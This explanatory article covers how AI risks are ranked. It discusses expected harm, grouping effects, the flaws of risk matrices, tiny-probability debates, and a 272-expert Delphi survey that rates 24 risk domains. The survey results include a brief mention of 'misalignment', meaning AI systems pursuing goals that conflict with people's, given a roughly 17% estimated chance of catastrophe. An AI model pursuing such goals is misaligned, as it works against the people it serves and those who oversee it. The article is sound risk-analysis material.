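# How to prioritise AI risks: probability, magnitude, irreversibility and institutional trust

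## What does it mean to put AI risks in order of priority?

Prioritising the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which harms to deal with first. Criminals use AI to clone voices and defraud people, and hiring software can discriminate against whole groups of applicants. Some researchers worry that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or help a few organisations gain lasting control over everybody else. Governments set priorities among these risks when they write laws, companies do so when they choose what to test before releasing a model, and funders do so when they choose which research to pay for. They have to choose because none of them has the money or staff to deal with everything at once.

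Prioritising AI risks usually produces a ranked list. Before estimating anything, people decide what the ranking is for and which harms to count together as one item. Those decisions determine a good part of the order, even though the list looks like a measurement.

### Basic terms

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a program that clones voices, and a risk is the possibility that the harm occurs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) defines risk in a similarly broad way, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. The European Union's AI Act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) takes as its starting point, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The broad definition is enough for listing risks, but ranking them requires something closer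 to the Act's definition, because one can try to estimate probability and severity.

Probability is the chance that an outcome happens within a stated period and under stated conditions. Magnitude, or severity, is how much harm the outcome does if it happens, measured in deaths, money or steps on a defined scale. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths comes to 1,000 expected deaths, the same as a certainty of 1,000 deaths. People disagree about whether those two cases deserve equal attention.

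Inherent risk is the risk without a particular set of safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once those safeguards are in place. Anyone using either term therefore needs to specify which safeguards they mean. If a company filters its chatbot's answers about dangerous viruses, the risk left after filtering is residual for the company, but inherent for a regulator considering a further rule.

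Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that would cost too much or take too long to repair. Death is the clearest example. Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on institutions such as courts, electoral authorities, regulators, science and the press.

### Size, effort and rules

Putting AI risks in order of priority can mean ranking them by size, either by how much harm to expect from each or by how bad each could get. A company's safety team does this for its own model before a release, because it needs to know which failures could do the most damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the size of the risks from AI as a whole. They note that their ranking reflects perceived danger, and that they did not ask how easy each risk is to reduce or which safeguards would work.

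A research funder needs to know where the next million dollars would do the most good. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, and another million dollars of work would cut it by 0.1%, saving 10 lives. A second risk has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, but the same money would cut it by 5%, saving 50. The money is better spent on the second risk, even though it is smaller. As Saeri and colleagues summarise ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This approach leaves out how much the extra effort would reduce each risk. That is reasonable if all the risks respond to effort about equally well, but there is little reason to assume they do for AI.

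When regulators decide which risks need binding rules, the incentives of the people who could reduce those risks matter a great deal. Developers have a reason to fix a product that keeps giving wrong answers, because otherwise they will lose customers. But if they slow down to make a model harder to misuse, they bear the burden alone while society at large benefits. Saeri and colleagues argue on these grounds that voluntary action will not be enough. They also write that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) as intolerable, which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. On this reasoning, a risk can need rules even if it is not the largest one, because it exceeds what society will tolerate.

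The three answers can easily differ. An enormous risk with no known remedy would top a list ordered by size. It might be a poor use of money for a funder of ordinary safety research, yet it could be a strong candidate for a rule that restricts deployment. When American states such as Vermont ranked their environmental problems, they typically separated two of these questions. Participants first ranked the problems by the risk they posed, then set priorities for action in a second phase. Published rankings of AI risks mostly order them by size, and readers who use them to guide spending are adding an assumption of their own.

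### Where the list of risks comes from

Somebody also has to decide what the items are. A risk domain is a named group of related AI harms that people rank as one item, such as "fraud and scams". One widely cited set of domains comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues maintain. They collected 74 documents, nearly all of which contained their own classification of AI risks, and copied out the risks named in them. The March 2026 version has 1,725 risks. The team sorted 1,506 (87%) of these into seven broad groups and 24 narrower ones; the rest lacked the necessary detail or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. Slattery and colleagues call the 24 narrower groups "subdomains", but they are risk domains as defined here, because Saeri's team had experts rate each one as a single item.

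Slattery and colleagues developed these 24 domains by adapting a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models by Weidinger and colleagues. They tried to fit the collected risks into its six areas and changed the categories where the risks did not fit, which added security holes in AI systems, competition between developers and the failures of AI systems themselves. They acknowledge that the starting framework influences how they see the risks. They also put each risk into the single category that seemed most relevant, although many risks span several, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

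The list also keeps changing. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) describes an earlier version with 43 frameworks and 23 narrower groups. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the maintainers added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025.

The repository has no estimates of likelihood or severity. Its counts measure what people write about, so they are not a ranking of priorities. Different counts also put the risks in different orders. Toxic content makes up 8% of the sorted risks, while weapons and cyberattacks make up 5%. Yet 60% of the documents mention weapons and cyberattacks and only 33% mention toxic content. Listing ten types of toxic content separately raises its share of the sorted risks without making it any more dangerous.

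### How grouping changes the order

People who rank environmental and health hazards faced this problem long before AI. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) points out that any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories, and that defining those categories requires value choices which can affect the ranking. Konisky, writing on comparative risk assessments, goes further and calls the effect of differences in project design "profound".

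How an agency groups risks can change their ranking even when its estimates of harm stay the same. Suppose it expects 10 units of harm a year from weapons and cyberattacks, 7 from fraud and 5 from disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks rank first. If the agency merges fraud and disinformation into one domain called "deception", deception ranks first with 12. If it instead keeps those two separate and splits the first domain into pathogens (6) and cyberattacks (4), fraud ranks first with 7.

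Something similar could happen with real answers. When Saeri's team asked experts to pick the three domains that concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the highest share. Disinformation and influence got 22.1%, and "loss of consensus reality", the breakup of a society's shared picture of the facts, got 21.6%. The last two are closely related. Merged into one item, they would have drawn between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts, depending on how many had picked both. With all other votes unchanged, that item would have ranked first unless almost four in five of those who picked loss of consensus reality had also picked disinformation.

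Merging does not always raise a domain's score, however. Deaths, dollars and votes add up, so broad domains score higher on those measures. Severity ratings on a five-point scale don't add up, and an expert who has both grave and mild cases in mind may well settle on a number in between. It can also be hard to tell which risks account for a broad domain's score. Saeri and colleagues note that "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to lone individuals misusing off-the-shelf tools. They also concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly also belongs in the "dangerous capabilities" domain.

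Another difficulty is that some of the 24 domains are causes of harm more than harms. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If an unsafe system then helps a criminal attack a hospital, the damage could be counted under competitive dynamics, cyberattacks or both. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on 86 academic documents, partly addresses this by listing 13 categories of large-scale risk separately from 50 sources that contribute to them. It puts the 13 categories in alphabetical order to avoid ranking them. However, they include "Irreversible change" and "Democracy", which covers the erosion of public trust in institutions, while other people use irreversibility and trust as criteria for judging every risk. Anyone who applied those criteria to this list would have to give "Irreversible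 change" a high score for irreversibility, regardless of how much it matters.

Morgan and colleagues suggest considering several ways of grouping risks and drawing on each. One could repeat the exercise several times with different categories, though they doubt that agencies would have the resources or patience and think that other groups in society might. A less demanding check is to merge and split the leading domains on paper and see whether the top of the list changes.

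### Four example risks

Four risks are useful for testing any ranking method because they differ so much. One is an engineered pathogen, a dangerous virus or bacterium that somebody designs with AI's help and releases. In the repository, this is a small part of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Another is AI-enabled fraud, in which scammers use AI to imitate a relative's voice or build convincing fake websites. Fraud takes up most of its domain, which also includes student cheating and sexual deepfakes.

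Concentration of power through AI is slower, with a handful of companies or governments controlling the most capable systems and gradually escaping the checks others place on them. Slattery and colleagues warn that a regime that had built AI deeply into its means of social control might be extremely difficult to dismantle. The last example is synthetic media, meaning realistic fake images, audio and video, which could lead jurors to doubt genuine evidence or voters to reject an honest count. It falls between two domains, disinformation and loss of consensus reality, so a ranking of the 24 has no single place for it.

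| Risk | Probability | Magnitude | Irreversibility | Institutional trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted engineered pathogen | Probably low in any one year; little experience to estimate it from | Could be extreme, with mass deaths | Deaths are permanent, and an outbreak may be hard to contain | Indirect; depends on how well health authorities cope |
| AI-enabled fraud | Already happening | Usually limited for each victim, large in total | Often repairable with money, though many victims never get it back | Some loss of trust in banks and official messages |
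| Concentration of power through AI | Disputed; a gradual process with no single event to count | Very wide, but hard to express in deaths or money | Possibly very high, since those in power can resist change | High; courts and regulators may lose their independence |
| Synthetic media that weakens trust in courts and elections | Fakes are already common; a general loss of trust is much less certain | Modest for most fakes, grave if courts or elections can no longer settle disputes | People can expose a single fake; lost trust may take years to return | Direct; the loss of trust is the harm |

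No risk ranks first in every column. Fraud is the most certain of the four, and the pathogen could kill the most people in a short time. Concentration of power may be the hardest to reverse, while synthetic media affects trust most directly. To rank the four risks in a single order, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each column, even with better data.

The order also depends on the period considered. Over a single year, fraud is likely to do more measurable harm than an engineered pathogen because fraud is already happening. But if the chance of a serious engineered outbreak were 1% a year, and each year were independent, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be about 40%. A lasting concentration of power would do harm in every one of those years, so a one-year ranking would leave out most of that harm.

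## How do probability and magnitude produce a ranking?

Once people have agreed on a list of risks and a time period, they still have to combine probability and magnitude into a single ranking. Four methods are common, and the same estimates can produce a different ranking under each.

Expected harm (E) is each outcome's probability (p) times its magnitude (s), summed over all outcomes: E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … Magnitude is measured in real units, such as deaths or dollars.

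A mean score works the same way, except that step numbers replace real units. If a scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic harm), an analyst multiplies each step number by its probability and adds the results. Saeri and colleagues calculated such a score for their 24 risk domains. The same answers also give a tail probability, the chance of an outcome at or above some threshold, such as the top step.

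A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, usually in three to five steps each. Its designers give every cell a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red, and users then place each risk in a cell. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review this and other techniques for companies that are trying to build AI as capable as people across most tasks. They note that the likelihood steps need a time horizon, and that a company can attach rules to the colours, such as always acting on risks in the worst corner. A company worried about catastrophes could weight severity more heavily than likelihood, giving top priority to a "global" consequence of middling likelihood and only second priority to a "major" consequence of the highest likelihood.

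MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* similarly plots the 24 domains on a chart of expected severity against the likelihood of significant harm. The chart resembles a matrix without cells, but its axes partly measure the same thing. Expected severity is already an average weighted by probability, so a higher chance of significant harm tends to move a point along both axes.

### Two risks, ranked four times

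Suppose experts spread 100 points over five severity levels according to how likely they think each level is. They do this for two risks, and an analyst then assumes a typical number of deaths for each level.

| Severity level | Deaths assumed | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 30 |

Risk A has a mean score of 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.4, and Risk B's is 3.1, so A ranks first. But A's expected deaths are 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,020, while B's are 310,010, about six times as many. B therefore ranks first by expected deaths.

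| Method | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.4 | 3.1 | A |
| Expected deaths | 50,020 | 310,010 | B |
| Chance of level 5 | 0% | 30% | B |
| Chance of level 4 or worse | 50% | 40% | A |

The mean score and the expected deaths give different rankings because each level adds one point, while deaths rise 2,000-fold from level 3 to level 4 and tenfold from level 4 to level 5. Averaging the scores is reasonable only for someone who thinks that going from 50 deaths to 100,000 is exactly as bad as going from 100,000 to a million.

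Scales like this are roughly logarithmic, so each level multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. The financial levels in Saeri's survey show this more clearly. Level 3 covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, level 4 covers $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion. If there is an even chance of losing either $10 million or $100 billion, the mean level is 4, which suggests a loss of around $1 billion, but the expected loss is about $50 billion. Averaging the levels gives too little weight to the most extreme outcomes, which account for most of the expected harm.

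This affects real rankings too. In the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied with a mean score of 3.49, although the experts on average put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

A weakness of expected deaths is that somebody has to choose a death toll for each level. Level 4 in the survey goes up to a million deaths. If a typical level 4 outcome killed 10,000 people, B's expected deaths would be about 60 times A's, but if it killed more than about 750,000, A would come first. Level 5 has no upper limit, and the table uses its lowest value, so B's lead could easily be larger than the table shows. Tail probabilities avoid these assumptions but depend on the threshold, as the last two rows of the table show. They also treat every outcome above the threshold alike, so two million deaths count the same as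 human extinction.

### What ISO and NIST advise

In the current edition of ISO 31000, ISO (2018) tells organisations to decide for themselves how to measure consequences and likelihood and how to determine the level of risk. The clauses on assessing and treating risk contain no instruction to match effort to expected harm, although Saeri and colleagues summarise the standard that way. The clauses list likelihood and magnitude among the factors to consider, along with timing, existing controls and confidence in the estimates. ISO says that organisations choosing how to treat a risk should balance the benefits against the cost and effort. It also warns that severe and highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, and recommends combining several techniques for them. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, and an ISO committee is working on a draft of the next one.

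The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to a formula in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that it is now updating. One part of the guide, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk by probability and magnitude together, much as the EU's AI Act does. Another part, *AI RMF Core* (2023), recommends prioritising by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". Because these criteria cover what an organisation can do about a risk as well as the risk's size, two companies with identical estimates could properly rank their risks differently.

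NIST also has a rule that overrides the ranking. Where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks sufficiently. The rule gives no probability, so the organisation has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

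### Where risk matrices go wrong

Risk matrices are popular in fields from highway construction to counter-terrorism, but *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that they can be seriously misleading. Part of the problem is that a matrix has only a few cells, so very different risks end up in the same one. Cox finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

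A risk matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce leak has negligible severity, so it comes out as a medium risk, while the ten-pound leak comes out as high. But the one-ounce leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

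*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why redrawing the cells would not fully solve this problem. If probability and severity are each scored from 0 to 1 and risk is their product, a probability of 0.9 with a severity of 0.2 is exactly as risky as 0.2 with 0.9, or 0.3 with 0.6. All points with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell borders are horizontal and vertical. Because the curves cross the borders, some points in a higher-rated cell carry less risk than some points in the lower-rated cell next to it.

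Cox asked which risk matrices would meet three modest conditions. Every red point should be riskier than every green one. A small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red. Risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. In the only three-by-three matrix with three colours that meets all three conditions, the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

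In that design, any risk in the lowest probability row is green, even if it could cause the worst outcome on the scale. This is because the row includes probabilities close to zero, and even the largest magnitude on the scale is small when multiplied by nearly zero. To rate an unlikely engineered pathogen red, an assessor would have to use probability steps that don't start from zero or give up one of the conditions.

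The most damaging result for risk matrices is that they can rank hazards worse than chance when more severe hazards are less frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and "high" means above 0.5, a hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is rated medium, because one of its ratings is high, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

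AI risks could well follow this pattern, as the contrast between fraud and engineered pathogens suggests. It is less clear how often the reversal happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tried a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data in which frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Risks within the green category differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirms the complaint about coarse cells. But the colours ranked the real infections correctly. The team produced a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data.

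Raters may also put a risk with uncertain consequences in different columns, even if they agree on every probability. Risk B's most likely level is 5, at 30 points in 100, but its median level is 3, so one rater could put it in the worst column and another in the middle one. Cox lists this among the reasons different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these points but argue that a matrix is cheap, quick and easy to explain, and that it prompts discussion of which risks are serious. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend them to AI companies despite the drawbacks. Cox himself recommends caution and a clear explanation of the judgements behind the ratings.

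Krisper would rather drop matrices. He proposes that analysts estimate plausible ranges in real units, simulate many possible outcomes and plot a curve of tail probabilities, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, also prefers numbers, but in simple models that managers then review. For a risk like lasting concentration of power, the numbers would be guesses, as would the choice of a matrix cell, but a range at least shows how uncertain the guess is. A matrix seems good enough for a first meeting but is a poor basis for dividing up a large budget.

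### Risks and projects that depend on each other

All four methods score risks one at a time, which works poorly when the risks, or the projects meant to reduce them, depend on the same factors. Organisations commonly score such projects and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that this fails to get the most benefit when the projects' results are uncertain and correlated.

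Suppose a foundation can afford two of three projects. The first two rely on the same software for detecting dangerous requests to chatbots. The software has a 50% chance of working, and if it does, each project saves 100 lives. The third project uses an unrelated method, which also has a 50% chance of working and would save 90 lives if it did. The expected numbers of lives saved are 50, 50 and 45, so the foundation funds the first two. The expected total is 100 lives, but there is a 50% chance that the foundation saves nobody. If it had picked the first and third, the expected total would have been 95, with only a 25% chance of saving nobody.

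A foundation that cares only about the expected number should still follow the list here. One that also wants to avoid complete failure should do as Cox recommends and compare whole sets of projects, the way investors compare portfolios.

The overall chance of a catastrophe depends on how correlated the risks are. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes always happened together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts to estimate this overall chance, and they think catastrophes in different domains are likely to be correlated.

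### Comparing deaths, money and rights

Most of the harms in the examples so far have been deaths. AI can also cost people money, invade their privacy, discriminate against them or damage democracy. To rank these harms together, somebody has to decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of another.

Saeri's severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. Its top level includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". If the two numerical thresholds are equally bad, a death is worth $100,000. US federal agencies have typically valued preventing a death at more than $10 million when assessing safety rules, and at that rate $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. A mainly financial risk can therefore reach the top level with about a hundredth of the harm required for a deadly one.

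Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also note that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. Two experts who agreed completely about what AI would do could therefore have given different probabilities of catastrophe.

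Koessler and Schuett write that a trillion deaths would clearly be worse than 100 million, but that it is very hard to compare either with lasting environmental damage or with a society where misinformation has left people unable to tell what is true. The comparison depends on ethical questions such as how much happiness, suffering and equality matter.

Ranking deaths against financial losses does not always require an exact value for a life. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths and another an expected loss of $5 billion. The first ranks higher for anyone who would pay more than $5 million to prevent a death. People who disagree about the exact value of a life may still agree on whether it is above $5 million, and therefore on the ranking.

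Rights and democracy have no natural unit, which makes the same exercise harder, and some people reject it on principle. They would say no sum of money makes up for abolishing fair trials. The usual reply is that governments make such trades anyway whenever they fund one programme over another, and that stating the exchange rate at least lets others object to it. This is convincing for budgets but less so for legal limits, because a court can stop an agency from using a discriminatory system without working out how many deaths discrimination is worth. Organisations can also keep the different harms separate, but they then need some other rule for combining them.

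### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In the worked example, level 5 accounts for 97% of Risk B's expected deaths. For bigger catastrophes, even a very small probability can determine the ranking. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive equals 8,000 expected deaths, so it would rank above a risk that is certain to kill 5,000.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning much further in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom deliberately uses a low estimate of 10 million billion (10^16) possible future lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, which few other projects could match. Bostrom concludes that anyone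 acting out of impartial concern for humanity should make reducing existential risk a dominant priority.

Some critics dispute the number of lives at stake because they don't think people who never come to exist have lost anything. If we exclude these people, extinction would still mean 8 billion deaths, but the stakes would be about a million times smaller.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, accepts that future people count but argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that later risks may prevent them from ever living. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of only this century's risk adds f × v. Even removing all of it adds only v, the value of one century, whatever r is. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires assuming that the risk will later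 fall to a very low level and stay there. That could happen if humanity is now in an unusually dangerous period, but the assumption needs its own argument.

Other critics object to letting tiny probabilities decide anything. Bostrom himself described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. The man is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but however low a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Similarly, people could push their favourite risk to the top of a list by describing an ever larger catastrophe. Nobody has the evidence to tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the ranking could depend entirely on which number the analyst writes down.

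Ignoring any probability below some cutoff makes the ranking depend on how people group the risks. With a cutoff of one in a million, a risk of one in 100,000 stays on the list. But if people split that risk into 20 separate scenarios of one in two million each, every scenario falls below the cutoff and is ignored.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas raise a deeper difficulty in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Applied to harms, their argument runs roughly as follows. A 99% chance of 10,000 deaths seems worse than 1,000 certain deaths, and a 98.01% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse again. If each further step lowers the probability by a hundredth of itself and multiplies the deaths by ten, then eventually a minute chance of an immense harm should be worse than the 1,000 certain deaths. The two ways to avoid this conclusion are both unattractive: accepting that at some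 step a tiny drop in probability outweighs a tenfold increase in deaths, or denying that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next. However, the number of deaths soon exceeds any population that could exist, so the argument has less force for a ranking that counts only people now alive.

The dispute over tiny probabilities may not apply to extinction risk from AI, because that risk may not be tiny. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Even a tenth of that would be far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and nobody needs an exotic theory to take a 0.3% chance of 8 billion deaths seriously. But a funder has to ask how much a particular grant would reduce that chance. The answer may be one in a billion, with hardly any evidence to support it, and then the dispute does apply.

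## How did 272 experts rank 24 AI risks?

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on how much harm each of 24 AI risk domains would do by 2030. They published the results in June 2026. Most surveys about the dangers of AI cover the technology as a whole, so they measure how worried people are but don't help anyone choose between work on fraud and work on bioweapons.

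### Who the experts were

Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research, policy or government, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. About 84% met both requirements. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, national policymakers and risk managers from financial firms among the participants. Most of those who named their employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Only nine worked for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, three people were from Latin America and two were from Africa.

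The team emailed a list of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public sign-up form and approached people through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so panellists came through the form or the networks, and it is not known how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. People who think AI risks are overblown have little reason to volunteer for three rounds of questions about them, so the panel may under-represent their views.

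The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which employs two of the paper's 188 authors, paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Many of the authors sat on the panel, although a core team of five ran the study.

### Three rounds and five levels

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. In September the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with others' comments, and could revise their own. The team repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

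The method is meant to clear up disagreements caused by misread questions and leave the genuine ones visible. After reading the comments, one panellist revised their scores for competitive dynamics because they had decided that severe harms could start with developers cutting corners on safety. The survey form filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

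Experts estimated harm only for the domains they claimed to know, about eight on average, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each domain, they divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The team thought a shorter period would tie people's answers too closely to what AI can do now, and a longer one would add a lot of uncertainty without making the answers more useful.

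The experts did this under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards against AI risks. The business-as-usual estimates account for today's safeguards, so they are lower than estimates for AI with no safeguards would be. The other scenario adds cost-effective safeguards, but the experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% in five domains.

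The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. Three of them look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
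| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven types of harm are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, discrimination, human rights violations and privacy violations. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, also says on its website that if a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

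### The business-as-usual results

On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 domains. Catastrophic harm here means level 5 in any of the ten areas. These are the five domains with the highest mean severity:

| Domain | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | Experts rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
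| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

Three domains tie at an average of 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe (level 5) range from 16.6% for competitive dynamics to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. They can still tie because the points below level 5 average about 3.19 for competitive dynamics, compared with 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

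Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead would move false information from fifth place to eighth at best. In Saeri's figures, that chance is about 14% for governance failure and about 17% for misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 17% for environmental harm. The site wrongly names fraud as the experts' top concern, so its figures should be treated with some caution, but its figure for environmental harm is at least consistent with the paper's 12% for the same risk with safeguards in place.

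The intervals show how far each average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They are wide and overlap heavily, so another panel could easily have produced a different order. False information's interval also extends below 10%, so the count of 18 could change too. Saeri and colleagues say they use 10% only as a reference level for comparing domains, and that small changes to the severity scale could push some domains across it. The intervals account only for chance differences in who was on the panel. If most experts in the field are wrong in the same direction, the true probability could lie well outside them.

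### What worried the experts most

The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three domains that most concerned them over the next five years. This time everyone saw all 24 domains, whatever their expertise. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality, and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by about 22%. If everyone had picked three at random, each domain would have received 12.5%. The top domains received about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose even the top one.

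Weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities are in the top five for both expert concern and severity. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five only for severity. The two rankings differ most on overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people becoming dependent on AI or trusting it where it is likely to fail. This risk ranked 8th by expert concern but 20th by severity.

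Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The comments give some support to the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance described a silent erosion of human judgement that reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse. The scale has no column for people's capacity to think for themselves, and a slow decline may not cross any threshold by 2030. But the concern question doesn't measure how much worse one choice is than another, so it can't replace the severity estimates.

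### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts also rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Vulnerability combined contact with AI and the harm someone would suffer if things went wrong. Responsibility combined the duty to act, the ability to act and a role in causing the harm.

The experts' median vulnerability rating for AI users and for members of the public affected by AI was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Their median responsibility rating for the affected public was only 2 or 3 on most risks, compared with 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 on most risks, and assigned them comparatively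 little responsibility. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy.

The same split exists in aviation, where passengers face the danger of a crash and manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Saeri and colleagues point out that binding standards and legal liability hold those organisations to their duties, while comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. However, regulators can't use the survey to decide exactly whom to hold liable, because experts gave one overall responsibility rating that did not separate those who should act from those who could.

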